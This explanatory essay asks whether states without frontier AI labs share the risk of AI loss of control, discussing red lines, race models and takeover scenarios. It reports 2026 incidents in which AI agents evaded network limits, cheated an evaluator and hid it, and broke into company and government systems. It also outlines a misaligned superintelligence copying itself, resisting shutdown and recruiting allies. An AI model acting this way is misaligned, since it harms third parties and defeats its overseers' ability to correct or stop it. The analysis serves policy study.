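# Whether states without frontier AI labs share the risk of losing control of AI

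## What is the claim that every state shares an interest in keeping AI under control?

In AI safety, loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Many researchers, campaigners and former political leaders want governments to agree on international prohibitions, known as red lines, to make this less likely. A handful of companies in the United States and China train the AI models that cause most of the worry, but the prohibitions would apply everywhere. Advocates justify this by arguing that countries without an advanced AI company would also suffer from a loss of control, and so would also benefit from the prohibitions.

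Most states have no frontier AI lab. Whether they share an interest in keeping AI under control depends a good deal on what "loss of control" means, and people use the term for quite different things.

### Loss of control, global and limited

The definition above comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts worked on the report. Nominees from Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and other countries far from the frontier of AI development commented on the draft, so the leading powers did not develop the concept alone.

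In this account, losing control of an AI system requires three things. The system must be able to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans, and defeat attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use those abilities against the wishes of the people in charge, which usually means that it is misaligned, or has goals its developers did not intend. Finally, it needs an opportunity. An AI system with access to cloud computers might run copies of itself there, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity.

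Specialists disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control.

The question became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did between May and July during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of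 the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps. The UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Panel in 2025.

In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel defines loss of control more loosely than Bengio and colleagues do, as any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", regardless of how costly it would be to regain control. The OpenAI agents plausibly meet this definition. They probably do not meet the stricter one, since people did stop them and nothing in the Panel's account suggests that this was extremely costly. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the successful halt as evidence that people will keep control of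 more capable agents.

The phrase "loss of control" covers both a break-in at two companies and human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, rated twelve scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both, and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with extinction. They warn that the boundaries between these degrees are not exact.

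*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mainly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Even in the impossible cases, humanity might survive indefinitely, but with no say over its own affairs.

Two categories are enough to discuss which countries bear the harm. Global loss of control ends in human extinction or in humanity's permanent loss of power over its future. This definition is wider than the strict degree of Stix and colleagues, who left human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature. A limited incident does serious damage, but people contain or reverse it. An AI agent knocking out a region's payment networks for three weeks would be an example. The Hugging Face breach was much smaller and is better read as a warning of limited incidents than as a full example.

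The two categories differ in where the harm falls. Extinction affects everyone, while a failed payment network hurts its users and then the people who trade with them. An argument that works for extinction may therefore fail for the payment network. Advocates who speak of "disasters" in general are making both arguments at once.

### Red lines against loss of control

A red line is an internationally agreed prohibition on an AI behaviour or use. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the fullest public statement of the idea, though there are other appeals on the subject, such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. They launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300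 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a campaign explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. A red line on use might prohibit people from using AI for mass surveillance of a city's public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A red line on behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it will not do the forbidden thing even when a user instructs it to, and to demonstrate this before release. Proposals about loss of control mostly concern behaviour.

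Two examples come from the Global Call. One would ban developing or deploying AI that can copy itself or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. The other, the "termination principle", would ban developing systems that people could not immediately switch off if they lost meaningful control of them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes another proposal, which would require developers to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial and cloud-computing services, so that the models could not gather money and computing power for their own purposes. The proposal drew notable support, but not consensus, at a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries in London in December 2025.

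These rules would affect different people. Nobody in Norway or Nigeria trains frontier models, so a ban on self-replicating AI would require very little of either country today. It would become a burden later if a company there wanted to build something close to what the ban prohibits, or if enforcement involved restricting the supply of chips. But the rule about financial services, depending on its wording, could apply to a bank in Oslo or Lagos that wants an AI agent to move its customers' money.

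Some red lines are also much easier to write than others. The campaign explainer contrasts self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which is harder to outlaw because a rule would have to distinguish a system that collects computing power for its user's harmless project from one that collects it to become more powerful. According to the explainer, developers of today's large language models also probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a behavioural red line. A strict rule, read literally, would therefore stop the frontier companies first.

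The Global Call's organisers endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That makes the Call easy to agree with, but what a government would be agreeing to is still undecided.

### States without a frontier lab

In 2026, American and Chinese companies train the most capable AI models. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The United States and China are the frontier powers, and a state with no lab at or near the frontier is a latecomer state.

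Two latecomer states can have almost nothing in common that bears on AI except the lack of a frontier lab. The word "latecomer" misleadingly suggests poverty. Norway is a latecomer, yet it is one of the richest countries in the world per head, and its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in American companies that build frontier models and in companies that make the chips for them. Nigeria, also a latecomer, has about forty times as many people and a small fraction of the income per head. AI use varies just as widely. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of the working-age population uses AI tools in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and less than a tenth in many lower-income economies.

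France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India are borderline cases. France has Mistral, a Paris company that trains large models. South Korea has Naver and LG AI Research, and its factories make much of the memory used in AI hardware. The United Arab Emirates has the technology group G42, and the money and energy for very large data centres. India has a huge software industry and hosted the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, in February 2026. All four are behind the United States and China, so they count as latecomers. But a company in one of them could conceivably advance far enough for a red line to restrict what it does, which is hard to imagine for a Nigerian company in the next few years. The four are also middle powers, meaning latecomer states with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence others.

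### The entrenchment objection and the shared-interest reply

The entrenchment objection is that red lines for protecting humanity also preserve the lead of those who already have advanced AI, whatever the motives of the people proposing them. The leaders built their models before there were rules, a rule made now would hold back later developers, and the leaders would have the most say in writing it.

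Some published proposals are open to this objection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states found to comply with an international agency's safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition whose non-proliferation efforts would focus mainly on states outside it, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The comparison with nuclear weapons does little to answer the objection. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who favours a treaty on AI sums up the nuclear one as a deal to "keep the nuclear states with nukes" while trying to stop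 the rest of the world from getting them. The organisers of the Global Call cite the same treaty as proof that agreement is possible.

Still, the two chip schemes are aimed at outsiders, and a poor state could join. The superintelligence proposal would also restrict frontier research inside the coalition, so any leading power that joined would have to stop as well. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the states that were ahead when everyone stopped would keep their lead.

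Latecomers also have other priorities. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), technologically advanced countries tend to focus on breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, whereas developing countries want access to the technology, training and local applications. The leading countries dominate standard-setting, and many developing countries have no meaningful part in it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, similarly called fair access to computing power and data essential for India and the Global South in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

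The claim is that all states gain from preventing loss of control of AI, so a rule to prevent it also serves latecomers to the technology. In the FAQ of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers write that even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders", and that cooperation against global and irreversible threats is "the most rational form of national self-interest". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who announced the Call at the UN, goes further and calls cooperation "the only rational way to pursue national interests" in the face of such threats. Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the international organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, writes of "our vital common interest" in preventing serious and potentially irreversible damage.

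Signatories of the Call from latecomer states include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister, and civil-society groups from the Gambia, Bangladesh and Nepal. Their support shows that the argument appeals to people far from the frontier, but not that any government accepts it, because the Call collects the signatures of individuals and organisations.

The organisers wrote about a common interest as part of their case that red lines are feasible, in response to doubts that hostile governments could ever agree. It is a good answer for the United States and China, because each could cause a catastrophe, each would suffer from one the other caused, and each can offer restraint in return for the other's. A state that trains no frontier models, such as Nigeria, has no such restraint to offer, so the argument needs an extra step before it applies there.

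In *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO explains that advocates of red lines want to prevent catastrophic misuse and keep technological progress safe. Red lines may well leave room for innovation in general, but that does little to answer the entrenchment objection, which is about who will do the innovating.

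In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI. He addressed his call to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains, rather than to every state (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A negotiation among those countries would include South Korea, but Nigeria would probably have to rely on the participants to protect it.

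### Three claims in one

The shared-interest reply is really a chain of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Equal harm:** a loss of control would reach every state equally.
- **Common gain:** every state therefore gains from preventing it.
- **Reason to support:** every state therefore has reason to support a particular rule.

The claim is that every state gains from preventing a loss of control over AI, even after subtracting what it gives up to do so. Without that condition the claim would be trivial, because every state is better off if a danger disappears without anyone giving anything up.

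People who would be equally harmed by a disaster may not all gain from preventing it. In an old apartment building, for example, a gas main might leak and cause a fire that would destroy all eight flats. Two flats have gas heating. The other six are waiting for a connection, and an elderly tenant in one of them has no heating at all. If the only way to rule out a fire is to shut off the gas for good, and the chance of a fire is tiny, she may do better to take the risk than to spend every winter in the cold.

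If the leak were bad enough, even she would give up her connection to be rid of the danger. Common gain would then be true, but she could still have no reason to support the rule on offer. Say the building's managers propose to ban new connections but let the two flats that have gas keep it. She can want to prevent a fire and still vote against this, because the two flats' old boilers are the most likely cause of one and the rule leaves them running. She might prefer a rule that makes everyone pay for inspections. Or she might not vote, because the owners of the two heated flats will decide the matter whatever she does.

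Prevention can also be worthwhile for every state even if the harm would be unequal. If a fire would cost one tenant half as much as her neighbour, both still gain from a cheap enough precaution. Evidence that the damage would be uneven is therefore not enough to refute the claim that all states share an interest in keeping AI under control. But to give a government a reason to sign a specific agreement, advocates must show more than that extinction would spare nobody.

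### The parts of a state's risk

To test the claim of equal harm, we have to say what makes a danger larger for one state than another. Researchers who study floods and earthquakes usually start with the hazard, meaning the harmful event and its probability. They then ask three questions about the place it might strike, and the same questions work for AI.

Exposure is the extent to which a state's people and systems lie within reach of the harm. Vulnerability is how much damage the state suffers from a harm that reaches it. Coping capacity is its ability to detect, contain and recover from the harm. In simplified form:

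*Expected loss = P × E × V × (1 − C)*

Here *P* is the probability of the event in a given period. *E* is the share of the country that the event could reach, *V* is the share of its value that the exposed part would lose if nobody responded, and *C* is the share of that loss the country can prevent or undo.

Exposure alone is a poor guide to risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a limited incident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A rich, heavily digital country has an exposure of 0.8, a vulnerability of 0.3 and a coping capacity of 0.75, meaning it can undo three-quarters of the damage. Its expected annual loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.06 per cent of everything it has. A poorer country has far fewer systems within reach, so its exposure is only 0.3, but its vulnerability is 0.5 and its coping capacity is 0.2. Its expected annual loss is 0.01 × 0.3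 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12 per cent, which is twice the rich country's loss with less than half the exposure.

Nobody has measured these quantities for loss of control, and measurements might show the opposite, but there are reasons to expect differences. Commenting on the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind" where institutions, skills and data are lacking. Gill was speaking of unequal benefits, but a country that depends on systems it did not build may also find them hard to repair. Low use of AI does not guarantee low exposure either. Hugging Face was not the company running the tests, and the Panel warns that a local failure could spread across national borders.

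In the case of extinction, exposure and vulnerability in the formula are both 1, coping capacity is zero, and every state's expected loss, as a share of what it has, equals *P*. The assumption that all states would be harmed equally looks safest here. But a latecomer also has less influence over the outcome in this case than in any other, because *P* depends mainly on what a few companies in two other countries decide to build.

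## If humans lost control of AI everywhere, would any state be spared?

Advocates of red lines have their strongest case when they warn of global loss of control, whether it ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI system that could overpower the United States could presumably also overpower Norway or Nigeria. But it would also have to reach those countries and have a significant effect there, and the argument that it would do both rests on a series of assumptions.

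### Why the location of the lab might not matter

Suppose a data centre in California is running a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It has goals its developers did not intend, and they might switch it off. It could achieve almost nothing once off, so it has a reason to stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several ways it might try. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do, or persuade the people in charge to leave it on. It could also break into critical systems or steal sensitive information, and then bargain.

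An AI system could succeed in copying itself only if nobody noticed in time and suitable computers existed elsewhere. Large models need a lot of specialised hardware, most of which is in a few countries, so the copies would be more likely to end up in Virginia or Abu Dhabi than in Lagos. That would do little to protect Nigerians, because people in Lagos already use chatbots that run on other continents, and an AI system could act there over the same connections.

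The system would then need money and people to do physical work for it. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) suggests that it could hire people, threaten them or win them over. The report came from a workshop that their think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held with the Canadian government in 2025. In the report's scenario, the system may seem helpful for a while, offering its human allies new medicines, or weapons to use against their enemies.

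Some of those allies could be latecomer governments. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI system sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, preferably ones with little to lose and much to gain. A government that the leading powers have shut out of frontier AI fits that description fairly well. The scenario assumes only that at least one of the world's more than 190 governments would accept.

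The assumption that the system could eventually do without people is much harder to meet. It would have to use robots to run power stations, chip factories and mines, and to repair the robots themselves. Until it could do that, people could in principle stop it by cutting the power, though they would suffer terribly.

The AI would also have to defeat any army sent against it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, a superintelligence that nobody controlled would have the same advantage over everyone, including the state that built it. A country such as Norway, whose armed forces are much weaker than those of the United States, would be unable to stop it either.

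Even then, the system might leave Norway alone. It would threaten the country only if its goals called for a great deal of land, energy or material, or for removing anyone who might interfere. Rendall and colleagues think the main worry is harm as a by-product, which requires no hatred of people, and cite Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. Many researchers expect an AI system with almost any goal to find more power and resources useful, but one with modest aims might soon stop acquiring them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and think it would probably end in extinction. Rendall and colleagues are less sure and consider the question open.

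### Could distance protect anyone?

If every assumption holds, there is nowhere to hide. If one of them fails, geography may start to matter.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the idea that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes what they found about three possible weapons. An AI system that fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would cause a cataclysm, but probably not extinction. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

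Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, which gives remote places a real advantage.

They have none against the third weapon, industrial gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and people produce more plastic than that every year. An AI system could make the gases in any country with a chemical industry, so it could kill everyone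 in Nigeria without having a computer, factory or accomplice there.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the relevant physical systems, got people to help while hiding its plans, and could keep running after society collapsed. The last condition matters most for a remote country. If the system depends on power stations that people run, the collapse of industrial society would shut it down too, and farmers in rural Niger would be more likely to survive than office workers in Chicago. If the system can keep itself running without people, isolation would only give a remote country more time.

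Complete extinction is also too strict a test of whether every state would be harmed. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the countries they take, because they do not have to. An AI system could take away humanity's power over its future while most people were still alive, and then do anything else at its own pace.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. The largest danger is that AI systems would expand industry until the Earth was unfit for people, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing everyone would probably delay this expansion by less than a month, and the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint preference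 for keeping people alive might therefore be enough to save them. One reader replied that the chance of an AI system caring even that much was no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

These guesses are very speculative, as the author says, but geography plays little part in them. An AI system with a slight preference for human survival might keep people in a shelter while it destroyed the biosphere, whether they came from Oslo or Lagos. Location might matter more during the takeover. A system that was not yet dominant would have most reason to attack those who could still threaten it, mainly states with large armies and data centres.

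AI might also leave poor regions alone, at least while it had no use for their resources. But these regions have sunlight, land and minerals, and an expanding industrial system would have a use for all three. The people living there would keep their land only until those resources were needed.

### Islands as refuges

Researchers have studied in some detail which places would best survive a global catastrophe, and islands do well. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience, the surrounding water moderates the climate of large islands, and their governments can close the borders easily. Small islands such as Tuvalu do much worse because they face rising seas and tsunamis and tend to have tiny economies.

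Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient to disasters that block sunlight and ruin harvests. For pandemics, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1, on which Australia gets 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. None of these countries has a frontier AI lab, so if refuges worked against AI, some latecomers would be safer than the frontier powers. But the five countries on Boyd and Wilson's list, which do not include Nigeria, have less than half a per cent of the world's people.

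Even the best refuges, such as New Zealand, are fragile. Modelling cited in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* suggests that a nuclear winter would cut the country's crop yields by 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the scenario. Its society might collapse even if it grew enough food. Boyd and Wilson warn that a halt in trade could lead to rapid social breakdown, because New Zealand has a precarious energy supply and cannot make some essential components.

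All this research concerns disasters that have no aims, so its findings transfer poorly to an adversary that can plan. An AI system could get past a border closure that would stop a virus, for example by bribing a customs officer or waiting for the border to reopen. Survivors of a nuclear winter can plant normally again once it ends, but an AI system that had taken over the other continents would still be there. New Zealand would run short of fuel and medicine, and that AI system might be the only seller. The findings do apply if the AI system collapses along with the societies it attacked, or if the catastrophe is a nuclear war between the frontier powers.

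### Control by someone else

The claim of equal harm therefore holds up well for extinction. It is less clear for permanent disempowerment, because states have very different amounts of power to lose. The United States would lose its place as the most powerful country in the world. Nigeria has little say in world affairs today, so it would mainly lose the ability to govern itself and the chance of having more influence later. Nigeria's loss would still be enormous, but it is not obviously equal to that of the United States.

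The shared-interest reply also leaves out what each state would get if humans kept control of AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could place itself at the top of a world that has never had a single ruler, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence might take that place instead. The United States can hope to be at the top, but Nigeria cannot, and has to compare being ruled by an AI system with being at the mercy of whoever controls one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the second outcome in a scenario called "Hyperpower", in which a single company or government has a superintelligence that obeys it. Everyone else is practically powerless, and a small group may be able to impose its values permanently.

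*The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman wrote for an American audience, helps compare these fears. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, and show that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous in three ways.

The first danger is war. China would see a superintelligence that could disable its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, so it might attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building one. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to strike if it could not steal the research. If secrecy failed and China stole the research, the United States would lose its lead.

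The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely it is, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it worse. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, and safety researchers could not keep up either. Competition would also pull people and money away from safety work.

The last risk is concentration of power inside the winning country. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, so an American project meant to defend democracy could lead to its overthrow in the United States.

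Katzke and Futerman treat American supremacy as the prize of the race and list the loss of American democracy among the dangers. For a country outside the race, American supremacy is itself a danger. Even if the United States avoided war, kept control of the system and remained a democracy, Nigerians would have no vote in its elections.

A numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much this matters. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it refrains, and it regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction. The United States therefore builds, because it thinks disaster is less likely that way.

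A latecomer might accept the same odds but regard domination by either power as a disaster. For that state, disaster is certain if the United States builds, because the result is either loss of control or American supremacy. If the United States refrains, the chance falls to 20 per cent, although the same restraint doubles the danger for Washington. A close American ally might see things much as Washington does. Norway, a NATO member since 1949, would probably not regard American supremacy as a disaster on the scale of extinction.

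### Which danger would a latecomer put first?

South Korea might worry most about war, because its memory-chip factories could become targets and a war over Taiwan would be nearby. New Zealand has less to fear from nuclear war than most countries, for the reasons given in the island studies, so it might worry relatively more about loss of control.

For most latecomers, the harder comparison is between loss of control and foreign domination. In the example above, an American project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and a 90 per cent chance of leading to American domination. Domination is the larger expected harm if it is more than one-ninth as bad as extinction. A government in a country that remembers colonial rule may well think it is. Others would side with the physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman cite. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might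 set fire to the atmosphere, he thought even slavery under the Nazis was preferable to risking the end of humanity.

The ranking also depends on how hard superintelligence would be to control. If the chance of failure were 50 per cent, loss of control would rank first for anyone who thought domination even slightly better than extinction. Governments that are confident American or Chinese engineers could control a superintelligence have more reason to fear domination by the United States or China. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control highly unlikely if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

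An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from this second fear. It is written for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and worries that the United States could end up producing, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. The essay proposes a two-stage defence.

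The first stage is to stay useful and hard to exclude. Middle powers would host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. They would also need a credible threat to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. If the United States pulled far ahead anyway, the second stage would be to insist that its superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

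Few states that are behind in AI could follow this plan. South Korea has memory chip factories to bargain with, but Nigeria has nothing comparable. And when one middle power obtains a guarantee for itself, not every state that is behind benefits.

The second stage also conflicts with the red lines. As the essay acknowledges, the guarantee would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the AI system, replace it or switch it off. A middle power that wanted this protection would be asking for something very close to what the Global Call's "termination principle" prohibits. If the system then turned out to have unintended goals, nobody could correct it.

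A pause avoids this conflict, and the essay recommends that middle powers demand one if they see the United States heading for total dominance. Barnett and Scher, whose main concern is extinction, reach a similar view. They rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, for war and for locking the world into a bad political order. For an internationally coordinated halt, they rate the first two risks as low and the third as medium. A latecomer can therefore favour a halt without first deciding which danger it fears most.

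A state without a frontier lab does have to decide which dangers it wants a red line to prevent before it favours a narrower one. Suppose a rule allowed the frontier powers to build superintelligence once they had shown that they could control it. The rule could remove the danger of global loss of control but leave every latecomer under the winner's power. Its supporters could truthfully say that it protected everyone from extinction, but the objection that it would entrench the winner would still be right.

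### The risk without the upside

An American or Chinese leader who pursues superintelligence accepts some danger in return for a chance of supremacy. People in countries without frontier labs, such as Nigeria, face the same danger with no chance of supremacy, so they should oppose the race to superintelligence more strongly than those leaders do.

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) helps to show when this is true. In it, two states each decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore does as well as the winner when *W* is 0 and gets nothing when *W* is 1. If a superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of this.

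The model has no third state, but adding one is simple. A latecomer never wins, so its best result is always that of the safe loser. Compare it with a racer that has an even chance of winning:

*Racer's expected payoff = 0.85 × (1 − W/2) − 0.15 × C*

*Latecomer's expected payoff = 0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15 × C*

If both states assign a value of 0 to a world without superintelligence, each would prefer that nobody build it once *C* exceeds a certain level. The table gives that level as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

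| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Racer opposes the race if *C* exceeds | Latecomer opposes the race if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (benefits spread fully) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 2.8 | 0 |

If the winner's advantage, *W*, is 0.5 and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, the latecomer would oppose the race, while the racer would still favour it. If the winner takes everything, the latecomer has no reason to accept any risk. But if the benefits spread freely, the two no longer differ, so the argument depends on *W* being fairly large.

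One reply is that *W* may be small. Roussel and colleagues accept that the loser of a safe race may enjoy some spill-over benefits. The Forethought essay gives an optimistic account of how these benefits might reach other countries. AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that sell general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the value they create, and competition between AI companies could push prices down further.

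Latecomers would also get these benefits without paying to develop the technology. The equations omit that cost, which would reverse the result if it were large enough. With *W* at 0.5, a latecomer would do better than a racer if development cost the racer more than about a fifth of the value of a safe win. The latecomer might then worry less about the race than the racing countries do, while facing the same risk of extinction.

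The winner would largely decide whether the benefits arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could promise now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the gains, whoever wins. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to make the offer.

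A latecomer can't offer to give up its chance of winning in such a deal, because it has none. Norway owns shares in American AI companies and chipmakers, which would pay out for as long as the United States chose to honour them. Nigeria would have to rely on low prices or generosity.

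## Would a limited loss-of-control incident hurt states without frontier labs more or less?

Extinction would kill people in every country, but a loss of control that people managed to contain would hurt some countries far more than others. If AI agents broke into banks around the world, a farming village that trades in cash would be barely affected, while an island whose ministries, hotels and banks all depend on one foreign company's servers might be unable to pay its nurses.

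Nobody has yet seen a loss-of-control incident that caused serious damage which people then repaired. But AI agents got into other people's computer systems several times in 2026, and those cases give some idea of whose systems agents reach when people lose control of them, and who finds out.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case in a latecomer state comes from Australia. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during an internal test on 18 June entered a portal run by the government agency Services Australia. The portal contains private information from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the agent did not access individuals'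 medical records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no "broader compromises" to the country's network. According to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026), the agent did obtain non-public files, which may make this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The direct damage seems to have been small. It is more troubling that Australian officials heard about the breach almost three months after it happened, and OpenAI has apologised for not telling them promptly. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the Australian government as well. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a further intrusion at an Australian agency on 2 October.

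OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on the websites of American agencies. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). No non-public information seems to have leaked from any of the American agencies, and OpenAI warned the agencies. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the incidents while they were happening.

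Meta and Anthropic also reported incidents. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system during outside testing (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real computers. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them (the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

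These reports mostly concern rich countries, partly because that is where people have looked. OpenAI alerted "dozens" of institutions around the world that its agents may have interfered with their websites, according to Hays and Jamali's *OpenAI bots meddled with multiple US government agency sites* (2026). The research lab Transluce tried to reconstruct the agents' behaviour from the logs of a public web-scanning service. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), an account of this work by the small campaigning outlet YAC News, reports roughly 30,000 scans that appear to have come from agents between November 2025 and mid-September 2026. The earliest confirmed case, on 6 March, involved Thailand's narcotics control board. None of the attempted break-ins that Transluce saw seems to have succeeded.

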